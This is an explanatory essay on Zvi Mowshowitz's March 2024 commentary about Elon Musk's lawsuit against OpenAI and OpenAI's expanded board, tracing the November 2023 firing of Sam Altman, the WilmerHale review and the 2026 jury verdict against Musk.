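# Zvi Mowshowitz on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's new board, March 2024

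## Mowshowitz, OpenAI and the questions left open after November 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter about artificial intelligence. In March 2024 he covered two events at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued it, arguing that it had abandoned its original purpose. OpenAI had also announced the end of an inquiry into why its directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and a larger board that again included Altman. Mowshowitz discussed the lawsuit in a short section of his weekly roundup, "AI #54: Clauding Along", and the board in a long separate post, "OpenAI: The Board Expands". Much of what he wrote in March rests on a firm view of the November events that he had held for more than three months.

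Mowshowitz worked in gambling and trading before he wrote about AI. In *Bet on it*, on the Complex Systems podcast, he recalled that the idea of weekly AI posts came up while he was writing weekly posts about COVID. He said readers liked the AI posts, which grew to fill his whole working day. By 2023 he was writing more than 10,000 words a week, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. The series was still running in April 2026, when *Don't Worry About the Vase* published "AI #165".

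In a typical post, Mowshowitz quotes a news story, a company statement or a series of tweets at length and comments under each passage. The posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, where readers argue with them. He writes fast and warns subscribers that corrections after posting are common. He also writes as someone worried about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. On OpenAI he worked from press reports, official statements and what the people involved posted online, so his account of November 2023 can be no more accurate than those public sources.

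### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that this would take billions of dollars, more than they could raise in donations. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid of a nonprofit and a for-profit, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes, but their returns were limited. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.

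The nonprofit's directors controlled the company. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if that meant losing their stake. In May 2023 Altman presented this arrangement to the US Senate as a set of safeguards, saying that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes that testimony to argue against a later plan to restructure the company.

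Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had no vote on the board. Fortune (2023) noted that this was odd, since people who supply that much capital normally expect some say in how a company spends it. According to OpenAI's own description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), the board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only the technology that came before. The board's decision could therefore cost Microsoft a great deal. Altman ran OpenAI but held no equity in it.

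The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and no shareholder could vote them out. Mowshowitz concluded that such a board was essentially answerable to no one, and that anyone with a majority at a single meeting could take permanent control of it. He overstated this a little, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce a charity's purpose in court. But they do not hire and fire chief executives, and their powers had little effect in a fast-moving crisis.

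The capped-profit structure lasted until 28 October 2025. The nonprofit has since been called the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It still appoints the company's directors but now holds ordinary shares. At the time of the change it held 26% of them, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The new company has no profit caps, and Altman reportedly took no equity in it, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

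### The removal and the return

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board dismissed Altman because, according to OpenAI (2023), he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four directors behind the decision, called "the prior board" in later documents, were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he quit. Over the weekend Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a threat to leave for Microsoft, including Sutskever, who now said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By Wednesday the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive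 without a board seat and that an interim board would take over. Its members were Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers; and D'Angelo.

People still cite the staff letter as a verdict on Altman. The usual figure is that about 95% of employees signed, which matches the count of just over 737 of 770 in Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747, or 97%, by the end of Monday. The signatories told the directors they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI and complained that the board had produced no evidence for its allegations against Altman.

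Mowshowitz has always stressed that the letter committed nobody to anything. It was not contractually binding, but its wording was firmer than he makes it sound. The signers wrote of jobs at Microsoft "should we choose to join", but then added, in the text printed in another Fortune report (2023), "We will take this step imminently unless all current board members resign."

Staff accounts differ on whether the threat to leave was sincere. Unnamed employees told Business Insider in December that the letter was a bluff, that colleagues had felt pressured to sign, and that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft. They also cited a financial motive, since a planned sale of employees' shares was about to collapse along with the company. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon rejected all of this, recalling hundreds of people in a backyard, half the company signing between two and three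 in the morning, and a general belief that signing meant giving up their equity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story* (2023) quotes both accounts and finds them more compatible than Roon allowed. On its reading, staff wanted Altman back and would have left a company whose leaders they could not trust, but they mostly wanted OpenAI to carry on. That seems the most sensible interpretation. It also limits what the 95% signing rate can prove about Altman's conduct, since the directors had told staff almost nothing about what he was supposed to have done.

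### "The Battle of the Board"

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023) came out within a day of the deal. It argues that the whole affair was a fight for control of OpenAI, its board and its direction, and that Altman started it.

The argument depends on a count of votes. The board had six members before the firing. Altman had his own vote and could rely on Brockman's, so he needed two of the other four for a majority. If one of those four left, he would need only one of the remaining three. That majority could then appoint as many friendly directors as it liked.

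In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper with two co-authors on how companies and governments signal their intentions about AI. It compared OpenAI's safety efforts unfavourably with those of its rival Anthropic. The New York Times obtained an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded her, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". It also reported that senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board. Mowshowitz thought the paper was trivial and doubted that Altman believed it mattered. In his account, Altman used it as a pretext to try to remove Toner and shift the board's balance in his favour; the other directors found that Sutskever would side with them and fired Altman while they still could.

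The most serious charge came two weeks later, when the Times reported that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley, when they asked her, called this "absolutely false". Time magazine carried a similar account from two people familiar with the discussions. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that this "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". Mowshowitz argued that if Altman did say it, the board had a duty to fire him and should have said so publicly. In May 2024, Toner said under her own name that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

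Mowshowitz identified a second falsehood by Altman in the same Times story, but his evidence for this one is weaker. When the directors told Altman he was out, he asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive. Within hours he was fighting to return. Mowshowitz counts this as a clear case of Altman telling the board something untrue. But the Times wrote that Altman "changed his mind", and he may have meant the promise when he made it, having just lost his job.

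LessWrong readers objected to other points. One accused Mowshowitz of relying too heavily on the Times, which had implied, but never quite stated, that Toner's paper set off the conflict. Another thought the post generally careful about separating observation from inference, except in the claim that Altman started the conflict, which no outsider could know. The second criticism is fair, because Mowshowitz concedes in the post that "we do not know what motivated the board", and his headline claim is much more confident than that.

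Mowshowitz also argued that a nonprofit board's only real decision is whether to fire the chief executive. A commenter replied that four directors out of six could have appointed more directors who shared their views, taken Altman off the board but kept him as chief executive, or publicly backed Toner and demanded a safety plan. Other readers answered that none of this would have stopped Altman from trying again, and that the four were never firmly united anyway. Sutskever changed his mind within three days, which supports the second point. It also suggests that the directors needed to act quickly if they were going to act at all, though it hardly excuses how badly they prepared.

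Mowshowitz was scathing about the board's preparation. He wrote that it "utterly failed" to explain itself, and that even Emmett Shear, whom it brought in as interim chief executive that weekend, could not get a full explanation. His explanation for the silence was that the directors had many small examples of behaviour they thought untrustworthy but no single damning one, and that an audience that hears ten examples tends to judge the case by the weakest.

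The one remark that became public hurt the board badly. The staff letter alleged that the board had said destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The Times later attributed the remark to Toner, in reply to an executive who had told her that the board could not have a duty to let the company die. Mowshowitz defended the logic, arguing that an OpenAI wholly under Altman's control might serve the mission worse than no OpenAI, but he could not believe she had said it out loud.

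### Where safety came in

Mowshowitz rejects the view, common at the time, that Altman's firing was a revolt by directors afraid of AI. In March 2024 he wrote, "as I have previously said", that the firing was not about safety. *OpenAI #12*, his 2025 return to the subject, calls the safety story a false narrative that Altman's allies spread.

The November post is less clear about the role of safety. It describes Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as wanting a slower and more careful company than Altman did, and reports that Sutskever thought Altman was moving too fast. It also lists actions that the board might have held against Altman, including his fundraising in the Gulf for a chip company, a planned hardware venture that posed an obvious conflict of interest for a chief executive with no equity in OpenAI, and a product launch that Mowshowitz assumed had gone ahead despite safety concerns. Several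 of these points involve disagreement about safety, but Mowshowitz denies that it was the reason for the dismissal. On his account, the directors fired Altman over his conduct towards them, and their views on AI mattered because they gave Altman a reason to want different directors. The distinction holds up, but a reader who had only the November post could reasonably miss it.

### What was open on 1 March 2024

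The November deal postponed the main questions. According to the Times, Altman had given up his demand for a board seat and agreed to an investigation once both sides accepted Summers. OpenAI announced on 8 December that Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The two formed what OpenAI later called the Special Committee, which would receive the findings. On 1 March 2024 the review was still under way, and outsiders did not know whether it would clear Altman or damage him, or whether the findings would be made public.

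The board was also incomplete. It had three of a planned nine directors, and Microsoft was entitled to a non-voting observer. Because directors choose new directors, those three would decide who controlled OpenAI for years to come. Mowshowitz had written in November that "the succession problem is everything", and he did not think Altman had won yet, because D'Angelo had voted to fire him and neither Taylor nor Summers was clearly his ally. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* likewise described the new board and the investigation as threats to a happy ending for Altman. In December Mowshowitz grew more hopeful because the interim directors were keeping quiet during the review, although Altman's camp wanted them to clear his name quickly.

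Sutskever lost his board seat in the deal, and Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) called his future at the company uncertain. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" toward him and that they were discussing how he could continue his work. That work mattered to people with Mowshowitz's worries because Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. More than three months later, OpenAI had still not announced what he would do. On 12 March, Mowshowitz described him as "in limbo" and thought it a worse sign the longer it went on. He wanted Sutskever either back leading that team and free to speak or, failing that, out of the company.

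## Musk's lawsuit and the emails OpenAI published

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. Many accounts give the date as 1 March because his lawyers filed late on a Thursday and the press reported it on Friday, as in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024). The dispute took more than two years to reach a jury, and by then little remained of the complaint Mowshowitz had made fun of in March 2024.

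### What Musk alleged

Musk's *Complaint* (2024) centres on what he called the Founding Agreement. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 to set up a nonprofit that would develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. It would also be open-source, publishing its technology for others to use unless safety required otherwise.

Musk pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, rather than producing a single signed contract with these terms. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a lab whose technology would belong to a foundation and serve the whole world, and Musk answered, "Agree on all." The certificate committed the nonprofit to seek to open-source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable" and dedicated its property irrevocably to its charitable purposes. Musk's evidence that OpenAI agreed to be a nonprofit was much stronger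 than his evidence that it agreed to be open-source, because "when applicable" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion and the parts of Altman's email that Musk quoted contain no promise to publish anything.

Musk made five legal claims, starting with breach of contract. As a fallback, he claimed promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. He also accused the defendants of breaching a duty to use his gifts for their intended purpose, and of unfair business practices. Finally, he demanded an accounting of where the money had gone. By his figures, he gave more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020.

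Musk's boldest allegation was that GPT-4 already was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence, which excluded AGI. OpenAI had released the model in March 2023 without publishing its design. Musk cited its exam results, including a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam for lawyers, and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called it "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. But an incomplete version of AGI is not AGI. OpenAI's definition, which Musk quoted, is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-4 did not meet that definition, since it could not do even a lawyer's job despite passing the exam.

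OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding whether the company had reached AGI, and Musk argued that it was no longer fit to do so. He alleged that Altman had hand-picked the new directors after his return in November 2023, that Microsoft had approved them, and that they would always have a reason to delay declaring AGI. He made the hand-picking charge "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove. The charge also fits poorly with press reports that both sides had accepted Summers. Musk also alleged, again on information and belief, that the prior board had fired Altman partly because of a breakthrough towards AGI. This is close to the safety explanation for the firing, which Mowshowitz rejects.

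Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to continue publishing its research and technology, and to stop Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else from using the nonprofit's assets for private gain. He also asked it to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, and to make a similar ruling on Q*, a system that Reuters had reported OpenAI was developing. He said he would give any damages to charity.

### OpenAI's reply, email by email

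OpenAI responded to the lawsuit on its website on 5 March, before filing a response in court. OpenAI (2024) quoted Musk's old emails to argue that he had known about the changes he was now suing over and had at times wanted them.

The post begins in late 2015, when Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he added. OpenAI's quotation omits the words "This is real," which follow the $1 billion figure in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. According to OpenAI, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. (The figure of $38 million in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) roughly matches what the complaint lists for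 2016 to 2018.) Musk therefore gave less than 5% of the sum he had offered to guarantee. This is embarrassing for him because he accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke one, since a donor who gives less than he offered can still object to how a charity uses his money.

OpenAI's account of 2017 was more damaging. The company wrote that its leaders, including Musk, had concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars a year and that only a for-profit company could raise it. Musk then asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. He stopped his funding during the negotiations, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. OpenAI refused Musk's terms because it thought no individual should have absolute control over it.

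Musk's complaint describes the same months very differently. According to the complaint, Brockman and others proposed the for-profit, and Musk told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He wrote that he would give no more money until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The two accounts are compatible, because Musk could have wanted a for-profit that he controlled and, once he couldn't have it, insisted on a nonprofit. On that reading, he did get an assurance from Altman, but he did not object in principle to OpenAI making a profit.

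OpenAI later published more evidence for its side. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) said that Musk had agreed to a for-profit in the summer of 2017 and had set up a company for it that September, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Conversation notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* show Musk agreeing with Sutskever that a new company bound to the mission sounded better than an ordinary corporation beside the nonprofit. They also discussed keeping the nonprofit alive in some form, which resembles what OpenAI eventually did.

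When those talks failed, Musk suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. In early February 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". He left later that month and, by OpenAI's account, told the team he supported it in finding its own way to raise billions. In December he warned that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. These emails fit poorly with his complaint that OpenAI serves one of the world's largest companies, since he had wanted it to join a public company of his own.

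In the last email, sent in 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup." Fortune (2024) treated this as Musk approving secrecy, and it is very strong evidence against him on the open-source half of the Founding Agreement. It has no bearing on the other half, because Sutskever wasn't asking whether investors could make money.

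OpenAI was harsher in court. Its lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported in a separate article.

### "Oh Elon"

Mowshowitz made a few short remarks, most of them around the full text of OpenAI's reply. In "AI #54" he called the suit "profoundly silly" and left the legal argument to a thread by the lawyer Cecilia Ziniti, whose view he summed up as "there was no contract that was breached and no GPT-4 is not AGI".

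Ziniti's points address the breach of contract claim and the AGI claim well, but they don't cover the whole complaint. Musk had added promissory estoppel in case a court found no contract, and had argued that OpenAI owed him a duty to spend his donations on their stated purpose, whatever the status of the Founding Agreement. Mowshowitz didn't discuss either argument.

Mowshowitz wrote, "I fully support OpenAI being closed", but he thought Sutskever's explanation was "a pretty rich use of the word 'open.'" Wanting OpenAI to keep its technology secret makes sense for someone worried about existential risk. In his complaint, Musk describes AGI as perhaps the greatest existential threat we face, yet he asks a court to make a leading lab publish its work, which would put powerful models in more hands.

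Musk had offered on social media to drop the suit if OpenAI changed its name to ClosedAI. "Here is how seriously Elon is taking this," Mowshowitz commented, and his table of contents described the lawsuit as an attempt to force a name change. He read too much into a joke, since Musk went on to fight the case for more than two years and testified for three days.

Mowshowitz also looked for news of Sutskever, whose position at OpenAI was still unclear. The 5 March post listed him as an author, and Mowshowitz wondered whether Sutskever might be "a little bit back".

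Mowshowitz's most original complaint was that the black bars OpenAI used to hide words in the published emails were as long as the text underneath. Anyone could type out the likely names in the same font, measure them and rule out those that didn't fit. Several people pointed out this flaw, including Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Mowshowitz gave one of the emails to Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which came up with the same hidden name as he had. He admitted that he had guessed it from context almost at once, and that the length of the bar didn't rule out the only other plausible candidate, Google's co-founder Larry Page.

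It bothered Mowshowitz that OpenAI would one day have to handle cybersecurity, intelligence and game theory around superintelligent AI, yet could not black out a name properly. That is a reasonable worry about the company's habits, and the mistake was easy to avoid, since bars of one fixed length would have revealed nothing. But the mistake is weak evidence about how well OpenAI protected its models, because the people who prepare a blog post during a lawsuit are probably not the people who secure the servers.

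Others took Musk's grievance more seriously. On 1 March the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote a column headlined "Elon Musk Is Right About OpenAI's Hypocrisy". A reader could agree with her and still expect Musk to lose, because hypocrisy is not a legal claim. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a court brief that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

### The second lawsuit

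Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024, before any judge ruled on it, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. That November he asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from becoming a for-profit until the court decided the case.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in March 2025 but offered an early trial that autumn. News reports treated the ruling as a defeat for Musk. The journalist Garrison Lovely disagreed in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* (2025), and he had a point, because a judge who thought the claims worthless would have had little reason to hurry them to trial. But the early date did not hold. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, six months before the trial began, so the refusal mattered more in practice than the offer of an early trial.

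The case had narrowed by then. In May 2025 the judge threw out Musk's claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in another's interest) and let claims of fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. The jury was eventually asked to consider breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). In a charitable trust, someone gives property for a charitable purpose, and whoever holds it must use it for that purpose. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Neither claim required the jury to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

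Musk's demands had also changed. He had previously led with the publication of OpenAI's research, but now he wanted Altman off the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and damages for OpenAI's own charity. Press reports put the damages at $134 billion or $150 billion. The danger of AGI fills the opening pages of the 2024 complaint, but when Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, the judge said existential risk was outside the trial's scope.

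OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that there was no evidence of any restriction on Musk's donations or of any commitment by OpenAI's leaders to keep it running as a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Altman's 2017 reply expressing enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure looks like some evidence of a commitment, though it falls well short of a promise to keep that structure forever.

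### Too late

The jury never had to choose between these accounts. OpenAI also argued that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, and that question came first on the verdict form. The Ringer (2026) reported that both sides had agreed to the form in advance. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge. She immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

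The deadline was counted back from the date of the federal lawsuit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gave the limit as three years. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had to show the harm came before a different date for each claim: 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. Musk testified that he came to understand what was happening to OpenAI slowly, in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer described the timing as convenient and the jury as unimpressed.

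Musk's 2024 complaint had already shown that this part of his case was weak. It dates the breach to 2023, but it also records that OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, that Musk then asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it, and that OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to an earlier model, GPT-3, in September 2020. Musk could reply that a capped for-profit under a nonprofit board was tolerable but the later, closer partnership with Microsoft was not. Still, he plainly knew years before he sued that OpenAI had a profit-making arm and a large commercial partner.

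Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In a statement quoted by The Decoder (2026), he wrote that there was no question Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was when. The jury had made no such finding. OpenAI's lawyers had argued at trial that the company needed the restructuring to compete with Google DeepMind. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn findings of fact. By early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling on an appeal.

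The verdict does little to show whether Mowshowitz was right to call the lawsuit "profoundly silly", because the jury didn't decide the two claims he mainly criticized, that there was a contract and that GPT-4 was AGI. He still looks right about both, and Musk went to trial on other grounds, which suggests that his lawyers came to see those claims as weak. But the first complaint also made a better argument, that a charity must use donations for the purpose for which it accepted them. A federal judge thought a version of that argument deserved a trial.

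That argument remains undecided. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that a verdict about timing does not settle "whether the complaint was right", and says the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purpose. A state attorney general could do this instead, but California's declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025.

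## The WilmerHale review and why Altman was fired

The jury in Musk's case never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charity, but it heard several of the people behind Altman's dismissal explain the decision under oath. In March 2024, outsiders had only press leaks, a few public statements and OpenAI's six-paragraph summary of WilmerHale's findings.

### The summary of 8 March 2024

According to the summary that OpenAI published on 8 March, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. The firm concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman led to his firing. It also concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers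 and partners.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement of 17 November accurately gave their reasons for firing Altman. But it also found that they had rushed the decision, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Special Committee recommended that the board endorse the November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both.

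The six-paragraph summary says why the directors fired Altman, but it neither confirms nor rejects their accusation that he was not consistently candid with them. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, went further, telling reporters on a call that the review had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing, according to the Washington Post. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) concluded that the review laid to rest speculation that Altman had been up to something "nefarious". The written summary doesn't support that conclusion, because a board can fire someone for one reason while other problems go unnoticed.

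### "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real"

In discussing the WilmerHale review, Mowshowitz relied heavily on one line in the Washington Post, in which a person the firm had interviewed said it offered no way to share relevant information confidentially. He reasoned that if Altman behaved as his critics alleged, investigators who wanted to find wrongdoing would have offered witnesses some protection. He also thought the summary of the review read like the work of people who wanted the matter to go away quietly, "exonerating the board in theory, saying they messed up in practice, and moving on".

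The point about confidentiality is weaker than he made it sound. It came from a single unnamed witness, and lawyers investigating for a company normally can't promise to keep a witness's words from that company, because the company is their client. OpenAI could still have set up an anonymous channel for the review. It announced a whistleblower hotline on the day the review ended, which Gwern took as a sign that no such channel had existed before.

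Gwern's *An OA update* (2024), a LessWrong comment, is at least as dismissive of the review as Mowshowitz's post. Gwern calls the review narrowly scoped and "a whitewash from the beginning", noting that lawyers can search 30,000 documents by keyword and that dozens of interviews would barely cover the people directly involved. Gwern had also heard that the investigators were not offering confidentiality.

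So it is a little surprising that Mowshowitz presents Gwern as the one who took the review more seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Gwern thought it had been a real threat to Altman, who had to avoid provoking anyone until it was over. The two views are compatible, because Altman could not know how the review would turn out. If Summers and Taylor had been running a serious inquiry, they would have had good reason to hide that from him, and even a "mostly fake" one might have turned up something they couldn't ignore. Mowshowitz wrote that the discussion convinced him he had underestimated how much reason Altman had to worry. He still rated the threat lower than Gwern did, and he did not change his mind about whether the investigators had really looked for wrongdoing.

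In contrast, a LessWrong commenter inferred from the same summary that WilmerHale presumably found no evidence that Altman had lied to the board, since lying to the board would surely mandate removal. Toner and McCauley had not published any proof of outright lies either. Another commenter replied that Toner had complained that Altman was not honest with the board, and had never complained about product safety, finances or statements to investors, the matters that WilmerHale ruled out as causes of his firing.

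The first argument relies too heavily on the word "mandate". Directors can decide that a chief executive misled them and still keep him, especially when nearly all his staff have just threatened to leave. The summary is decent evidence that WilmerHale found no single lie that was both serious and provable, but it does little to rule out a pattern of smaller ones.

### No written report

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in the New Yorker that the WilmerHale investigation had never produced a written report. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that continuing doubts about the review might require another investigation.

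Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes these passages and again calls the investigation "mostly fake". He reads the article as saying that Altman got Summers and Taylor to drop a promised inquiry into his past conduct and look only for specific crimes. OpenAI had described a broader review in 2024. It said that WilmerHale had examined the management and governance issues raised with the prior board, along with others the firm identified itself, and that the committee had given the firm the authority and resources to be comprehensive. Without a report, outsiders can't verify how far the lawyers looked. Taylor said the directors unanimously agreed that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

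A company can have ordinary legal reasons for not putting findings in writing. A court or regulator might have obtained a written report, and Musk had just sued OpenAI while the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether the company had misled investors. So the lack of a report doesn't show that WilmerHale did no work. But directors who joined later could not read the findings on Altman, whom they were supposed to oversee, and the New Yorker's sources disagree about whether all of those directors even heard the findings.

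In March 2024, Mowshowitz and Gwern both assumed that a full report existed and that OpenAI would keep it secret. They were not suspicious enough on this point. Calling the review "not real" still seems too strong, since it included dozens of interviews, but the 2026 reporting makes it much harder to treat the review as clearing Altman.

### The New York Times and Mira Murati

Shortly before OpenAI released the summary, the New York Times traced the firing to complaints from two of Altman's senior colleagues, Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati. The prior board had named Murati interim chief executive when it dismissed Altman.

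According to the Times, Murati approached some directors in October 2023 and described what some people considered Altman's playbook. He would first tell people what they wanted to hear, then try to undermine their credibility if they still resisted his plans or took too long to decide. She said she had already raised some of her concerns with Altman in a private memo. Sutskever raised similar issues at about the same time, and some directors feared that both would leave if nothing changed. Some also worried about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund Altman had started.

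Murati rejected this account. In a message to her team that she then made public, she wrote, "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam." She said individual directors had come to her and she had told them nothing that Altman didn't already know. She also said she had fought the firing "aggressively," and she accused the previous board of trying to make her a scapegoat. Sutskever's lawyer also denied that Sutskever had approached the board about Altman, but Gwern found this implausible.

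Mowshowitz went back and forth before deciding that both accounts could be literally true, though he allowed that either side might be lying. The accounts agree on the substance, since Murati confirmed that she had given directors feedback about Altman. They fit less well on who started the conversation, because "approached" is hard to reconcile with "never reached out".

He also doubted that the Times had found the main cause. He thought firing Altman was a strange way to avoid losing Murati and Sutskever, because the board would probably lose Brockman and other valuable people even if Altman left without a fight. The story also did not match the board's own explanation. Mowshowitz thought the complaints might have prompted the board to act in November rather than later. He found it conspicuous that the article did not mention AI safety, Toner or any attempt by Altman to change the board.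 The last two were central to his own account from 2023.

### An apology and a warning

Altman apologized in his statement on the new board. He wrote that he had believed a former board member "was harming OpenAI through some of their actions" and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". He did not name the board member, but Mowshowitz took him to mean Toner. Mowshowitz called the statement gracious but also thought it "kind of gives the game away". After reading it, he found it highly implausible that the dispute with Toner had not been an important factor in the firing.

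The apology is good evidence that the dispute was serious, but it does little to support Mowshowitz's more damaging claim that Altman misrepresented one director's views to others to get rid of Toner. The press had reported months earlier that Altman reprimanded Toner over her paper, and he could have owed her the same apology just for how he did that.

Toner and McCauley wrote in their own statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", and that they had told the investigators so. They hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. Mowshowitz concluded that they thought the investigation had not done its job and had little faith in the new directors. That seems right, since they would hardly have written this if they thought WilmerHale had settled the matter. The statement is also relevant to the LessWrong argument about lies,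 because it shows that two of the four directors who fired Altman had raised deception with WilmerHale. OpenAI's summary doesn't include what the firm concluded about it.

### Why the board did not expect a fight

WilmerHale found that the prior board had not expected the firing to destabilize OpenAI. Trying to see this from the directors' side, Mowshowitz wrote that chief executives very rarely fight back as Altman did, and he gave the removals at Uber and WeWork as comparisons. He added that Altman could have helped with the transition, as Altman had said he would, and then raised a fortune for chip factories, energy production or a rival AI company in which he would own a founder's stake.

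Mowshowitz still considered it a massive error, for five reasons:

- Altman had a reputation for relishing such fights and being excellent at them.
- The stakes were enormous, potentially the fate of the world.
- OpenAI was little without its staff and its relationship with Microsoft, and both could leave more easily than at most companies.
- Altman had no equity, so he would lose nothing if the company collapsed.
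- The directors knew their own position was weak. They lacked public standing, the trust of the staff, the full support of their interim chief executive and a secure choice of permanent successor, and they were unwilling to explain themselves.

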